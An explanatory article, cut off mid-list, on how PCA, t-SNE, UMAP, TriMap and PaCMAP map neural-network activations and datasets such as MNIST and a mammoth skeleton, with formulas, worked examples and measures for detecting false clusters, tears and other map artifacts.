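# t-SNE, UMAP, TriMap and PaCMAP for visualising neural network activations: what each preserves and how to check for artifacts

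## Hidden states as points, and what a flat map can keep

Dimensionality reduction replaces long lists of numbers with short ones while keeping some of the relations between the lists. If each short list has two numbers, the dataset can be drawn as a scatter plot with one dot per list. Researchers who study neural networks draw such plots of activations, the numbers a network computes internally between input and output. Four well-known methods are t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, 2008), UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection, 2018), TriMap (2019) and PaCMAP (pairwise controlled manifold approximation projection, 2020). None of them can keep every relation, so a cluster or gap in the plot may come from the algorithm and have no counterpart in the network.

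### From a network to a table

A transformer language model, such as GPT-2 or LLaMA, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Both add their output to a running vector called the residual stream. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation. It has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in LLaMA-7B.

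A collection of hidden states forms a table with one row per hidden state and one column per number in it. Each row is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the table has columns. Before plotting, the analyst has to decide where in the network to read the hidden states, which tokens to include, and whether a row represents a token or a whole input.

Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, recorded activations at six places in every block: the outputs of the two normalisation steps, of attention and of the MLP, and the residual stream after each of the two additions. They ran 64 passages of 2,048 tokens through LLaMA, which gave 131,072 rows at each place and about 25 million across all 32 blocks. A researcher who wants one row per input can keep only the last token's vector or average over the tokens. An image classifier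 often supplies one vector per image already.

For some figures, Ning and colleagues averaged hidden states over all passages, which removes the differences between texts and leaves those between positions and layers. A smooth curve in such a figure shows averages, and individual hidden states may scatter widely around it.

### Two distances

Every method below needs a definition of "close". Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, √(Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²). Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it ignores their lengths and ranges from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite directions).

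Euclidean and cosine distance can give a point different nearest neighbours. Take x = (3, 4), y = (6, 8) and z = (4, 3). The point x is closer to z (1.41) than to y (5) by Euclidean distance, but closer to y (0) than to z (0.04) by cosine distance, because x and y point in the same direction. Rescaling every vector to length 1 removes this difference, because the squared Euclidean distance is then exactly twice the cosine distance and both rank neighbours in the same order.

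Ning and colleagues used cosine distance for their UMAP plots, based on the hypothesis that language models represent features as directions. Cosine distance also keeps a few vectors of abnormal length, such as those of first tokens, from distorting the plot. Anyone who scores a map should use the same distance that produced it, or the score will mix the map's errors with differences between the two distance measures.

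### PCA, the linear baseline

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. The first two directions become the axes of the plot. PCA usually starts by subtracting the average vector, but Ning and colleagues skipped that step to keep the position of the origin. They also used PCA as a preliminary step, reducing LLaMA's vectors from 4,096 dimensions to 512 before drawing any maps.

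PCA projects points onto a plane, which can bring two points closer together but never push them farther apart. An empty strip between two groups in a PCA plot is therefore at least as wide in the original space, but groups that overlap in the plot may still be far apart there. Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026), in *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, scattered 1,000 points over five faces of a hollow cube and applied PCA. Four faces collapsed into the four edges of a square, and the fifth filled its interior.

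PCA can also miss the differences that interest a researcher, because it keeps the directions in which the data spread most, and those differences may lie along directions with little spread. Even so, *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that simple linear projections like PCA were used much more often than t-SNE and UMAP across biology, chemistry, physics and business.

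### Local and global structure

In *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) illustrate the main trade-off with data giving the positions of several planets, each with its moons. A local method is designed to put every moon in the right place relative to its planet, and the planets can go anywhere as long as they stay apart. A global method is designed to place the planets correctly, even if the moons around each end up in a heap.

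Local structure is the set of each point's nearest neighbours, and global structure is the arrangement of points and groups that lie far apart. PCA is a global method, while t-SNE and UMAP are local ones. Their designers gave up on preserving raw distances because distances tend to become nearly equal in spaces of many dimensions, and because earlier methods that tried to reproduce them often lost the neighbours too.

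Which kind a reader needs depends on the question. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 visual-analytics papers in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*. They judged t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but unsuitable for comparing distances between points or clusters, comparing cluster densities, or judging how well the known classes separate.

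### Why a plane must distort

A plane can hold at most three points that are all the same distance from each other. If A and B are one unit apart, any point one unit from both must lie where the unit circles around A and B cross. The circles cross twice, once above the line AB and once below it. If C is at the upper crossing, a fourth point D one unit from A and B must be at the lower one, which is √3, or about 1.73, units from C. Three-dimensional space can hold four equidistant points, as the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and a 768-dimensional space can hold 769.

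Near-equal distances are common in real data. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, analysed gene activity in mouse embryo cells and found more than 2.5 million groups of three to eight cells at roughly equal distances from one another. The cells were all close together in some groups and all far apart in others, but both kinds of group showed the same scatter after UMAP.

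Local methods try to preserve neighbours rather than distances, but a plane can run out of room for neighbours too. Suppose a hub point has many neighbours that are not neighbours of each other. If "neighbour" means "closer than r" on the page, a plane has room for at most five such points around the hub, because the directions from the hub to any two of them must be more than 60 degrees apart. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) proves a more general limit. For the overwhelming majority of possible neighbour networks on n points, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and non-neighbours apart grows with the logarithm of n, so two dimensions are not enough once n is large.

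The theorem is based on a count of all possible networks, most of which look random. The exceptions include chains, rings and separate tight groups, which fit easily in a plane. Activations have structure, so a particular table of them may do much better than the typical case, but how much better has to be measured.

### Artifacts a reader may meet

*Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts*, a 2017 evaluation, sorts the serious errors into false neighbours, which are points that appear close on the page but are far apart in the data, and tears, which separate points that are close in the data. Most of the patterns below come from one of these two errors.

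- False clusters. Ros and colleagues scattered 2,000 points at random over a flat square and gave them to t-SNE at a perplexity of 30 (perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours each point takes into account). The map showed clumps with gaps between them.
- One group split in two. A tear runs through a real cluster, and the reader counts two.
- Distinct groups merged. Two clusters land on the same patch of the page, as the points of the cube's opposite faces can in a PCA plot taken from the front.
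- Torn curves and surfaces. At a perplexity of 70, t-SNE unfolded the cube into a flat shape, which it could do only by cutting along some of the edges.
- Invented distances. From five equal clusters at random positions in three dimensions, t-SNE recovered all five, but it drew some pairs too close together and others too far apart.
- Hidden outliers. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that no t-SNE map can show one point at an extreme distance from all the others, whatever the data. In their experiments faraway points often ended up inside the clusters.

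The proof about outliers seems to conflict with Jeon and colleagues' view that t-SNE is suitable for finding them. This may be partly because "outlier" has two meanings. Analysts often use it for a point whose cluster membership is doubtful, which a local method can show. But if it means a point far from all the others, a list of distances is a more reliable way to find it than a t-SNE map.

### Measures of quality

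k-NN recall is the most direct check on local structure. For each point, list its k nearest neighbours in the original space and its k nearest in the map, and take the share of the first list that also appears in the second; then average over all points. A random map of n points scores about k/(n − 1), which is close to zero for a large dataset.

On real data, maps keep fewer near neighbours than the plots suggest. *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (Lause, Berens and Kobak, 2024) reports recall at k = 10 on three single-cell datasets. t-SNE and UMAP scored above 15% and PCA below 5%, and no method reached 40%. But more than 90% of the neighbours in the t-SNE and UMAP maps belonged to the right cell type, compared with less than 62% for PCA. t-SNE and UMAP had mostly replaced near neighbours with slightly more distant ones.

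Recall misses that distinction because it has a hard cutoff. If the tenth and eleventh neighbours are almost equally far away, replacing the tenth with the eleventh lowers recall as much as replacing it with a point on the other side of the dataset. Takaeda (2026), in *A Fixed-Radius Distance-Band Benchmark for Dimensionality-Reduction Fidelity*, adds that the cutoff favours methods like t-SNE and UMAP, which optimise neighbour lists directly. Takaeda works for the vendor of a competing method, but the point about the cutoff is simple arithmetic and doesn't depend on who makes it.

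Trustworthiness and continuity soften the cutoff by weighing each error by its size. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours. If a point is among the k nearest in the map but holds rank r in the original space, with r greater than k, the penalty is r − k. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025) gives the formula:

T = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] × (sum of all penalties)

Continuity uses the same formula with the two spaces swapped, so it penalises original neighbours that are no longer neighbours in the map. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

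Random triplet accuracy measures how well a map preserves global structure. Each triplet is three points drawn at random, one of which is the anchor. The score is the share of triplets in which the point closer to the anchor in the original space is also closer in the map. Guessing scores 50%. In a large dataset, a random triplet rarely includes a close neighbour of the anchor, so the measure depends almost entirely on long distances. Conventions for ties differ; *ibUMAP* (2026), for example, drops triplets with tied distances in the original space and counts ties in the map as errors.

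The silhouette score needs labels, such as cell types or the classes of an image dataset. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own group and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The point's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), and the silhouette score is the average over all points. Values near 1 mean tight, well-separated groups, values near 0 mean groups that touch, and negative values mean overlap. Unlike the other measures, it describes one space at a time, so to assess distortion one has to compute it in both the original space and the map.

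### A worked example with six points

Suppose three planets, A, C and E, have one moon each, B, D and F respectively. We assume all six lie on a line in both spaces to keep the arithmetic short.

| Point | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 30 | 31 |
| Position in the map | 1 | 0 | 31 | 30 | 11 | 10 |

The map keeps every moon one unit from its planet, but it moves the E–F pair between the other two pairs and reverses the order within each pair. We then take each point in turn as an anchor and rank the other five by their distance from it. Those five points form ten pairs, so each anchor gives ten triples. The last column shows how many triples keep their order in the map.

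| Anchor | Nearest to farthest, original | Nearest to farthest, map | Triples kept, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B C D E F | B F E D C | 4 |
| B | A C D E F | A F E D C | 4 |
| C | D B A E F | D E F A B | 5 |
| D | C B A E F | C E F A B | 5 |
| E | F D C B A | F A B D C | 5 |
| F | E D C B A | E A B D C | 5 |

With k = 1, recall compares only the first letter in each ranking. All six match, so recall is 100%. Triplet accuracy is 28 out of 60, or 47%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. A reader who trusted this map would find the right planet for every moon but get the layout of the planets wrong.

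These results depend heavily on k. With k = 2, every point keeps one of its two neighbours, so recall drops to 50%. Trustworthiness falls from 1 to 0.47 (1 − 16/30), because the six false neighbours have penalties of 3, 3, 2, 2, 3 and 3, which sum to 16. The silhouette score, with each planet and its moon as a group, is 0.92 in both the original space and the map, despite the rearrangement.

A map can also preserve large-scale distances but lose close neighbours. In the single-cell data of Lause and colleagues, PCA kept the distances between the centres of cell types better than t-SNE or UMAP did, but had worse recall.

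Good neighbour scores do not rule out false clusters either. On the flat square, where t-SNE had produced false clumps and gaps, Ros and colleagues found that trustworthiness barely distinguished the t-SNE map from a perfect PCA map. A narrow false gap displaces most points only slightly, and each keeps nearly all its neighbours, so the penalties stay small even though the map looks very different. They therefore proposed a Gap Index, which divides the map into triangles with data points at the corners and compares each triangle's share of the total area with its share in the original space. The index runs from 0, meaning no distortion, to 1. In a second test, they took a map of 5,000 points from a 200-dimensional ball and gradually opened holes in it. Trustworthiness and continuity hardly changed, while the Gap Index rose from 0.444 to 0.745.

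## t-SNE and UMAP on images of handwritten digits

MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, which gives 784 numbers, about as many as in a hidden state of the smallest GPT-2. The designers of t-SNE and UMAP both tested their methods on MNIST, as did many researchers who later compared the two. Each image is labelled with its digit. Neither algorithm uses the labels, but researchers colour the map with them to check whether images of the same digit ended up together.

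*Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) contains the first t-SNE map of MNIST. They used 6,000 of the images, reduced each one from 784 pixel values to 30 dimensions with PCA, and set the perplexity to 40. The ten digits separated almost perfectly, and images of the digit 1 were arranged by their slant. Most of the images in the wrong cluster were distorted digits, many of them hard to identify by eye. They also tried older methods on the same images. Isomap and locally linear embedding left large overlaps between digits, and Sammon mapping produced a ball in which only 0, 1 and 7 stood somewhat apart.

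### How t-SNE works

t-SNE converts distances in the data into probabilities, does something similar with distances in the map, and moves the points in the map until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible. For each image i, it gives every other image j a probability of being picked as i's neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two images in the data. The sum covers every image except i, so the probabilities add up to 1. They fall off along a bell curve centred on i, and the bandwidth σᵢ sets its width.

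The user chooses a perplexity, and t-SNE adjusts the bandwidth for each image until that image's probabilities have the chosen perplexity. The perplexity of a set of probabilities is 2^H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is their entropy in bits. If 30 images shared the probability equally, the perplexity would be 30. The bandwidth ends up small where images are densely packed and large where they are sparse. Typical perplexities lie between 5 and 50, and most current programs use 30 by default.

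The two directions can disagree: j may be a likely neighbour of i while i is an unlikely neighbour of j. t-SNE averages them:

pᵢⱼ = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n

where n is the number of images. The average also keeps outliers in play. An image far from all the others still spreads a total probability of 1 over them, so its position in the map makes a difference to the result.

In the map, t-SNE measures similarity with a different curve. If rᵢⱼ is the distance between two points in the map, then

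wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + rᵢⱼ²) and qᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / Z

where Z is the sum of w over all pairs. This curve has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls slowly. At a distance of 3, w is 0.1, while the bell curve exp(−r²) gives about 0.0001. The reason for the change is a shortage of room. Digit images vary in roughly ten independent ways, by van der Maaten and Hinton's estimate. In ten dimensions, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the volume by 1,024, but in a plane it multiplies the area by only four. A map that kept small distances accurate would have nowhere to put the images at moderate distances. With the heavy tail, a moderately low probability corresponds to a large distance in the map, so these images can move outwards. t-SNE therefore stretches moderate distances by design, which helps gaps to open between clusters.

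The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities:

KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

t-SNE penalises tears more than false neighbours, as the previous section defined them. If two neighbouring images lie far apart in the map, a large p multiplies a large logarithm, so the pair adds a lot to the loss. Two very different images placed close together add little, because their p is tiny. The only penalty is that the pair uses up some of the total q, which has to add up to 1.

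To reduce the loss, t-SNE moves each point a small step against the gradient, which is

4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ) wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ)

where yᵢ is the position of point i in the map. The part with p pulls points together, and the part with q pushes them apart. A pair attracts on balance when p is larger than q.

The original program took 1,000 such steps, starting from a small random cloud of points. For the first 50 steps it multiplied every p by 4, which is called early exaggeration. This makes clusters tight and leaves empty space between them, so they can move past one another before the map settles. Current programs usually multiply by 12 for the first 250 steps.

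### How UMAP works

*UMAP* (McInnes et al., 2018) derives the method from topology but also describes it as a procedure on a graph, and the graph description is enough to understand what UMAP computes. UMAP links each image to its k nearest neighbours. The n_neighbors setting fixes k and defaults to 15.

The program then gives each link a weight. Let ρᵢ be the distance from image i to its nearest neighbour. UMAP finds a bandwidth σᵢ for which the weights

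exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

add up to log₂ k over the k neighbours. The nearest neighbour always has a weight of 1. If the link from i to j has weight u and the link from j to i has weight v, the combined weight is u + v − uv. This is the chance that at least one of two independent events happens when their probabilities are u and v.

The second stage lays the graph out in a plane, normally starting from an arrangement computed from the graph itself. UMAP measures similarity in the map as 1 / (1 + a r^(2b)), a more flexible version of t-SNE's curve. It goes through the links again and again, using each one with a probability equal to its weight, and each use has two parts:

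- Attraction. Both ends of the link move towards each other along the line between them, by an amount proportional to 2ab r^(2b−1) / (1 + a r^(2b)).
- Repulsion. UMAP picks a few points at random, five by default, and pushes one end of the link away from each. The push is proportional to 2b r / [(ε + r²)(1 + a r^(2b))], where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

The steps shrink to zero over the run. Picking random points saves a lot of time because UMAP doesn't add up forces over all pairs or compute Z. On the full MNIST set, McInnes and colleagues measured 87 seconds for UMAP and 292 and 1,450 seconds for two t-SNE programs.

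### One digit with three neighbours

Suppose a handwritten 4 has just three neighbours: another 4 at distance 1, a 9 at distance 2 and a 7 at distance 3. We set the perplexity to 2 and n_neighbors to 3.

For t-SNE, a perplexity of 2 requires a bandwidth of σ = 1.16. For UMAP, ρ is 1 and the target is log₂ 3, or 1.585, which requires σ = 1.13.

| Neighbour | Distance | t-SNE probability p(j\|i) | UMAP weight |
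|---|---|---|---|
| Another 4 | 1 | 0.727 | 1 |
| A 9 | 2 | 0.236 | 0.414 |
| A 7 | 3 | 0.036 | 0.171 |

Both methods pull the 4 towards all three neighbours, most strongly towards the other 4. UMAP's weights are more even. The 7 has 17% of the nearest neighbour's weight in UMAP, compared with 5% in t-SNE. UMAP only pushes the 4 away from images outside the list, such as a 0. The original t-SNE also pulls the 4 very slightly towards them, but current programs compute attraction only for the nearest 3 × perplexity neighbours.

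Both methods also combine each link with the one in the other direction. If the 7 lies in a dense region and the 4 is not among its neighbours, the reverse value is zero. t-SNE then halves 0.036 to 0.018 (before dividing by n), while UMAP keeps 0.171.

Whether two images attract on balance in t-SNE also depends on Z. Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020) found in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* that Z ended at about 100n on the full MNIST set. At that value, any pair whose averaged probability exceeds 0.01 attracts at every distance in the map. All three pairs here exceed 0.01, even the 4 and the 7. The clusters keep their width because each contains thousands of images, most of which are not neighbours and push one another apart.

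Doubling the three distances to 2, 4 and 6 would not change the last two columns, because both bandwidths would also double. So neither method records the absolute distances from a point to its neighbours.

### Why both methods are near-sighted

The next table shows how the forces change with distance in the map. It uses a = b = 1 for UMAP and leaves out link weights and constant factors, including t-SNE's factor n/Z.

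| Distance in the map | Attraction, both methods | Repulsion, t-SNE | Repulsion, UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.00098 | 0.00099 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.000037 | 0.000037 |

At long range, the repulsion in t-SNE and UMAP is practically the same and falls with the cube of the distance. Two points 30 units apart repel each other about 27 times less than two points 10 units apart. Wang and colleagues call both methods "near-sighted". They give a slower rate for t-SNE, 1/r, but that counts only one of the two factors that shrink with distance.

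Few if any links connect the clusters of 0s and 1s, so there is almost no attraction between them. The repulsion depends only on where the points are in the map, not on how different the original images are. Once the clusters are well apart, moving them from 10 units apart to 30 barely changes the loss, so t-SNE and UMAP do little to correct a wrong distance between them. Wang and colleagues found that in a UMAP map of MNIST, most pairs of points were at least three units apart, and pairs that far apart exerted little force on each other.

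Many small repulsive forces can add up, and *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* concludes that repulsion is the main influence on the distance between clusters. But this repulsion doesn't depend on the original distances, so it cannot reproduce them. Any information in the map about how the clusters were originally arranged must come from the links between them, such as those between similar-looking 4s and 9s, or from the starting positions.

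Van der Maaten and Hinton, however, list long-range forces among t-SNE's advantages. They mean the attraction, which falls much more slowly than the repulsion, from 0.50 at one unit to 0.033 at 30 units. It can reunite two halves of a cluster that separated early on, but only because links connect the halves. The attraction is still weak at long range, so some clusters stay split.

Wang and colleagues gave UMAP a line that was already two-dimensional, so the method could have left it unchanged. Instead, UMAP returned a curve with a different overall shape, in which neighbours were still close together and other points farther away.

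### Changing perplexity and n_neighbors

Perplexity in t-SNE and n_neighbors in UMAP both control neighbourhood size, but on different scales. At a perplexity of 30, current t-SNE programs link each point to 90 others, though the distant ones have little weight. At its default n_neighbors of 15, UMAP links each point to 15 others.

Wang and colleagues mapped MNIST with several values of each setting. The methods that focus on local structure, particularly UMAP, separated the digits well. They also concluded that no obvious adjustment to the settings of t-SNE or UMAP gradually shifts the map's focus from local to global structure. This is because a longer list of neighbours adds more links, but pairs outside the list still don't attract each other, and their repulsion weakens with distance.

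MNIST is an easy case for these settings because it has about 7,000 images of each digit, so even 90 neighbours are little more than 1% of a group. The exact weights given to neighbours also matter little. Böhm and colleagues replaced t-SNE's graded probabilities with equal weights for the 15 nearest neighbours, and the map of the digits hardly changed.

A small set of hidden states is more sensitive to the number of links per point. If a group has 50 members and each point has 90 links, at least 41 of those links must lead out of the group. These links are often weaker, but they still pull the point towards other groups. McInnes and colleagues tested the effect of too few links on points scattered at random through a three-dimensional cube, which has no clusters or curves. Low values of n_neighbors turned the random unevenness into apparent structure, which they compare to seeing constellations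 among the stars. Low values can also break the graph into disconnected pieces, while high values average out fine detail. They advise particular care with fewer than 500 points, where UMAP's approximations can give poor maps.

The size of the smallest group that matters is therefore the number to compare with n_neighbors, or with three times the perplexity. A cluster that appears only when the number of links is very small may be sampling noise.

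### UMAP as t-SNE with stronger attraction

On the same digits, UMAP usually draws smaller clusters with more white space between them than t-SNE does. The two methods differ in their weights, loss, starting positions and optimisation, so the cause is not obvious. Böhm and colleagues tested one possible explanation by keeping t-SNE's exaggeration, which multiplies all attraction by a constant, on for the whole run. They measured k-NN recall at k = 15.

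| Attraction multiplied by | Map of the digits | k-NN recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard t-SNE) | Ten clusters with little white space | 0.34 |
| 4 | Smaller clusters, wide gaps; 4, 7 and 9 form one group and 3, 5 and 8 another | 0.12 |
| 30 | Clusters join up, for example 6 with both 5 and 0 | 0.06 |

The UMAP map looked like t-SNE with a factor of about 4 and had similar recall. The same was true of the other datasets tested. Whole layouts were compared using distance correlation, which reaches 1 when two sets of positions match perfectly up to rotation and scale. For most datasets the best match to UMAP came at a factor between 4 and 15, and always scored above 0.94. The score depends heavily on where the large clusters lie, so the maps were also compared by eye.

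Raising the factor from 1 to 4 made the clusters look much more distinct, but the map lost about two thirds of the near neighbours it had kept. White space between clusters is therefore not a reliable sign of a map's quality.

Strong attraction has advantages, though. Böhm and colleagues generated 20 round clusters in 50 dimensions, spaced evenly along a line so that only a few links connected each cluster with the next. Starting from random positions and without early exaggeration, standard t-SNE separated the clusters but lost their order. With an exaggeration factor of 30, it recovered the line, but the clusters almost disappeared.

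UMAP's maps show weaker repulsion than t-SNE's, although its loss function implies repulsion about 100 times stronger. The loss that McInnes and colleagues describe gives repulsion a factor of 1, while the corresponding factor in t-SNE, n/Z, ended near 0.01 on MNIST.

Böhm and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the random sampling. In the full loss, each attractive force on MNIST comes with about 4,700 repulsive ones (70,000/15), but UMAP applies only five. When they raised the number of sampled points from 5 to 500 and then 2,000, on a subset of 6,000 digits, the map grew and the white space shrank. When they weakened each repulsive force to compensate, the map stayed the same. They also wrote a version of UMAP that computes every repulsive force. On the full MNIST set, it matched ordinary UMAP when they cut the repulsion factor to 0.0001, but with the official factor of 1 the repulsion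 overwhelmed the attraction. The compact clusters therefore come from the sampling shortcut, not from the topology McInnes and colleagues used to derive the method.

Doubling the number of points also roughly halves the effective repulsion, so two UMAP maps with identical settings but different sample sizes balance attraction and repulsion differently. Differences in their empty space may have nothing to do with the data.

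### The same result from contrastive learning

Damrich, Böhm and colleagues (2022), in *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning*, reached the same conclusion with a different method, contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell real examples from random ones. Here the real examples are linked pairs of points, the random ones are pairs picked without regard to the data, and the model adjusts the positions in the map.

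Each pair's score in the model is w/Z. One form of contrastive learning, noise-contrastive estimation, adjusts Z along with the positions. In theory its best map is the same as t-SNE's, so it is in effect a faster, approximate t-SNE. Another form, negative sampling, fixes Z in advance at the total number of pairs divided by the number of random points sampled per link. For 70,000 digits and five random points, Z is about 490 million, or 7,000n. In t-SNE, Z usually ends between 50n and 100n.

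A larger Z requires larger values of w, and w can grow only if points move closer together. Linked points therefore bunch up into compact clusters. UMAP uses negative sampling and a slightly different similarity curve.

Damrich and colleagues then varied Z. At low values the digit clusters spread out and overlapped. The map closely resembled t-SNE at t-SNE's value and UMAP at UMAP's value. Above UMAP's value, the clusters began to merge. The theory assumes that the map can match the probabilities perfectly, which they acknowledge is impossible with real data. The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem, and their results agree with those of Böhm and colleagues. Damrich and colleagues recommend looking at several maps along this range to avoid relying too heavily on features of any one map.

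UMAP needs its shrinking steps because its repulsion is very strong at short range (9.0 in the table of forces) and can push a point out of its cluster. If the steps stay large to the end, the clusters look fuzzy.

*The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* attributes diffuse clusters more to attraction than to repulsion. At full step size and default settings, two linked points less than 1.07 units apart move past each other and end up farther apart than before. By the paper's formulas, points 0.5 apart would land about 1.7 apart. When the two forces were controlled separately on MNIST, large attractive steps made the clusters diffuse, while large repulsive steps mainly added jitter around them. Attraction therefore seems to be the main cause, though both contribute. With shrinking steps, the average distance between neighbours in the map fell from 1.71 to 0.56. The sharp edges of UMAP clusters therefore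 depend partly on the steps shrinking towards the end of the run.

### What the maps of the digits preserve

Standard t-SNE is better than UMAP at showing near neighbours and fine clusters. UMAP keeps fewer exact neighbours but shows more of the connections between related groups. Böhm and colleagues recommend t-SNE at its default attraction for studying neighbours and fine clusters, and UMAP or t-SNE with extra attraction for studying continuous change, such as how cells develop over time.

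McInnes and colleagues argued that UMAP captures more global structure than t-SNE. In their MNIST map, 0 and 1 lay at far corners, while 4, 7 and 9 formed one clump and 3, 5 and 8 another. But the same two clumps appeared when Böhm and colleagues strengthened the attraction in t-SNE. The clumps reflect the many links between similar-looking digits, which are real information about the data, but this does not make the lengths of the gaps meaningful. McInnes and colleagues also say that UMAP may not be the best choice when global structure is the main interest.

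Clear separation between the classes does not prove that a map represents the data faithfully. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a variant of t-SNE that maps 6,000 digits using information from all 60,000 in their copy of MNIST. When they gave each digit the label of its nearest neighbour, the error was 5.75% with the original 784 pixel values and 5.13% with the two map coordinates, so the digits were slightly easier to tell apart in the map. This is useful for finding groups, but it also means that the separation on the page can exceed the separation in the data. Bergam and colleagues proved that strongly and weakly separated clusters can produce identical t-SNE maps.

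In their review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich, McInnes and colleagues treat maps like these as a source of hypotheses to test separately. Unexpected clusters had led them to retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, and suspicious clusters can expose wrong labels or duplicated samples.

UMAP's min_dist setting is a distance in the plot, not in the data. Moving linked points closer together than this distance improves the layout little, and the program chooses a and b to fit. Raising min_dist from 0 to 1 changes b from 0.79 to 1.92 and spreads the points out. McInnes and colleagues call the setting "essentially aesthetic". UMAP uses it only after the neighbour graph is complete, so the same graph can give dense clumps at a low value and looser ones at a high value. The tightness of a clump is therefore not evidence of how similar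 its members are.

The size of a cluster is no more reliable. Both methods fit a separate bandwidth to each point, which removes most of the difference between dense and sparse regions. As in the example of the three neighbours, a group whose internal distances are all twice as large gets the same probabilities and weights. A set of nearly identical hidden states and a set of widely varied ones can therefore cover similar areas on the map. *DRtool* (2025), a paper on tools for verifying clusters, warns that cluster sizes in t-SNE and UMAP maps can be unreliable. One can compare how varied two groups are by computing the average distance between members of each group in the original space.

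## TriMap and PaCMAP on a three-dimensional mammoth

The Smithsonian Institution has published a three-dimensional scan of a woolly mammoth's skeleton, and researchers use 10,000 points from it to test methods like t-SNE and UMAP. Readers know roughly what a mammoth looks like, so they can see when a map loses the global structure, for example by separating a leg from the body. They can't check a map of handwritten digits this way, because nobody knows how the ten groups ought to be arranged.

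Wang and colleagues, who developed PaCMAP, mapped the mammoth skeleton with several settings of each older method. t-SNE broke it into false clusters. UMAP did better but still did not fully preserve the overall shape. TriMap kept the overall shape well but lost local detail, and PaCMAP seemed to keep both, including features such as the toes.

The mammoth is an easy test in one respect, because TriMap and PaCMAP both start from PCA by default and PCA discards only one of the mammoth's three dimensions. The PCA map is therefore a view of the skeleton from one side. With a hidden state of 768 numbers, PCA discards 766 dimensions and gives a much poorer start.

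### How TriMap works

Ehsan Amid and Manfred Warmuth introduced the method in *TriMap* (2019). It uses triplets of points, each with an anchor i, a point j and a point k that is farther from i than j is. It optimises the map to keep j closer to i than k is. This objective is close to random triplet accuracy, which researchers also use to score TriMap.

For each point, TriMap finds the 10 nearest neighbours and combines each with 5 random points that are not neighbours, which gives 50 triplets. It then adds 5 triplets in which both of the other points are random, for a total of 55 per point, or 550,000 for the mammoth.

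TriMap measures similarity in the map with the same curve as t-SNE, w = 1 / (1 + r²), where r is the distance in the map. The loss for one triplet is

ω × wᵢₖ / (wᵢⱼ + wᵢₖ)

where ω is the triplet's weight. Suppose j is 2 units from the anchor and k is 10 units away. The similarities are 0.2 and 0.0099, and the fraction is 0.047. If j and k swap places, it rises to 0.953. TriMap adds up the losses of all triplets and reduces the total in 400 steps.

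The weight is larger when k is much farther away than j in the original data:

ω = log(1 + 500 × (e^(δ − δₘₐₓ) + 0.0001))

Here δ is the squared distance from i to k minus the squared distance from i to j, after TriMap has rescaled both to allow for differences in density, and δₘₐₓ is the largest δ in the dataset. The weights can range from 0.05 to 6.2, but when Wang and colleagues gave every triplet the same weight, the maps of several datasets changed very little. This may be because the exponential falls so fast. A triplet whose δ is 10 below the maximum has a weight of only 0.07, so most of the weights in many datasets may be nearly equal.

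The triplets also explain less of TriMap's success than one might expect. About 91% of them include a near neighbour. If all of them did, and each added 1 to the loss when its order was wrong and 0 when it was right, a map could reach zero loss by keeping neighbours together, wherever it put the mammoth's head and tail. Only the 5 random triplets per point compare two distant points, and Wang and colleagues found that removing these had little effect, because most of the global structure came from the PCA start.

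### How PaCMAP works

PaCMAP replaces triplets with pairs and adds an attraction between points that are not neighbours. With the default settings, each point gets 35 pairs of three kinds:

- 10 near pairs, which link the point to its nearest neighbours. PaCMAP first divides each squared distance by the typical neighbour distances around both points, so that dense and sparse regions are comparable.
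- 5 mid-near pairs. For each one, PaCMAP draws six points at random and keeps the second closest.
- 20 further pairs, which link the point to random points that are not its neighbours.

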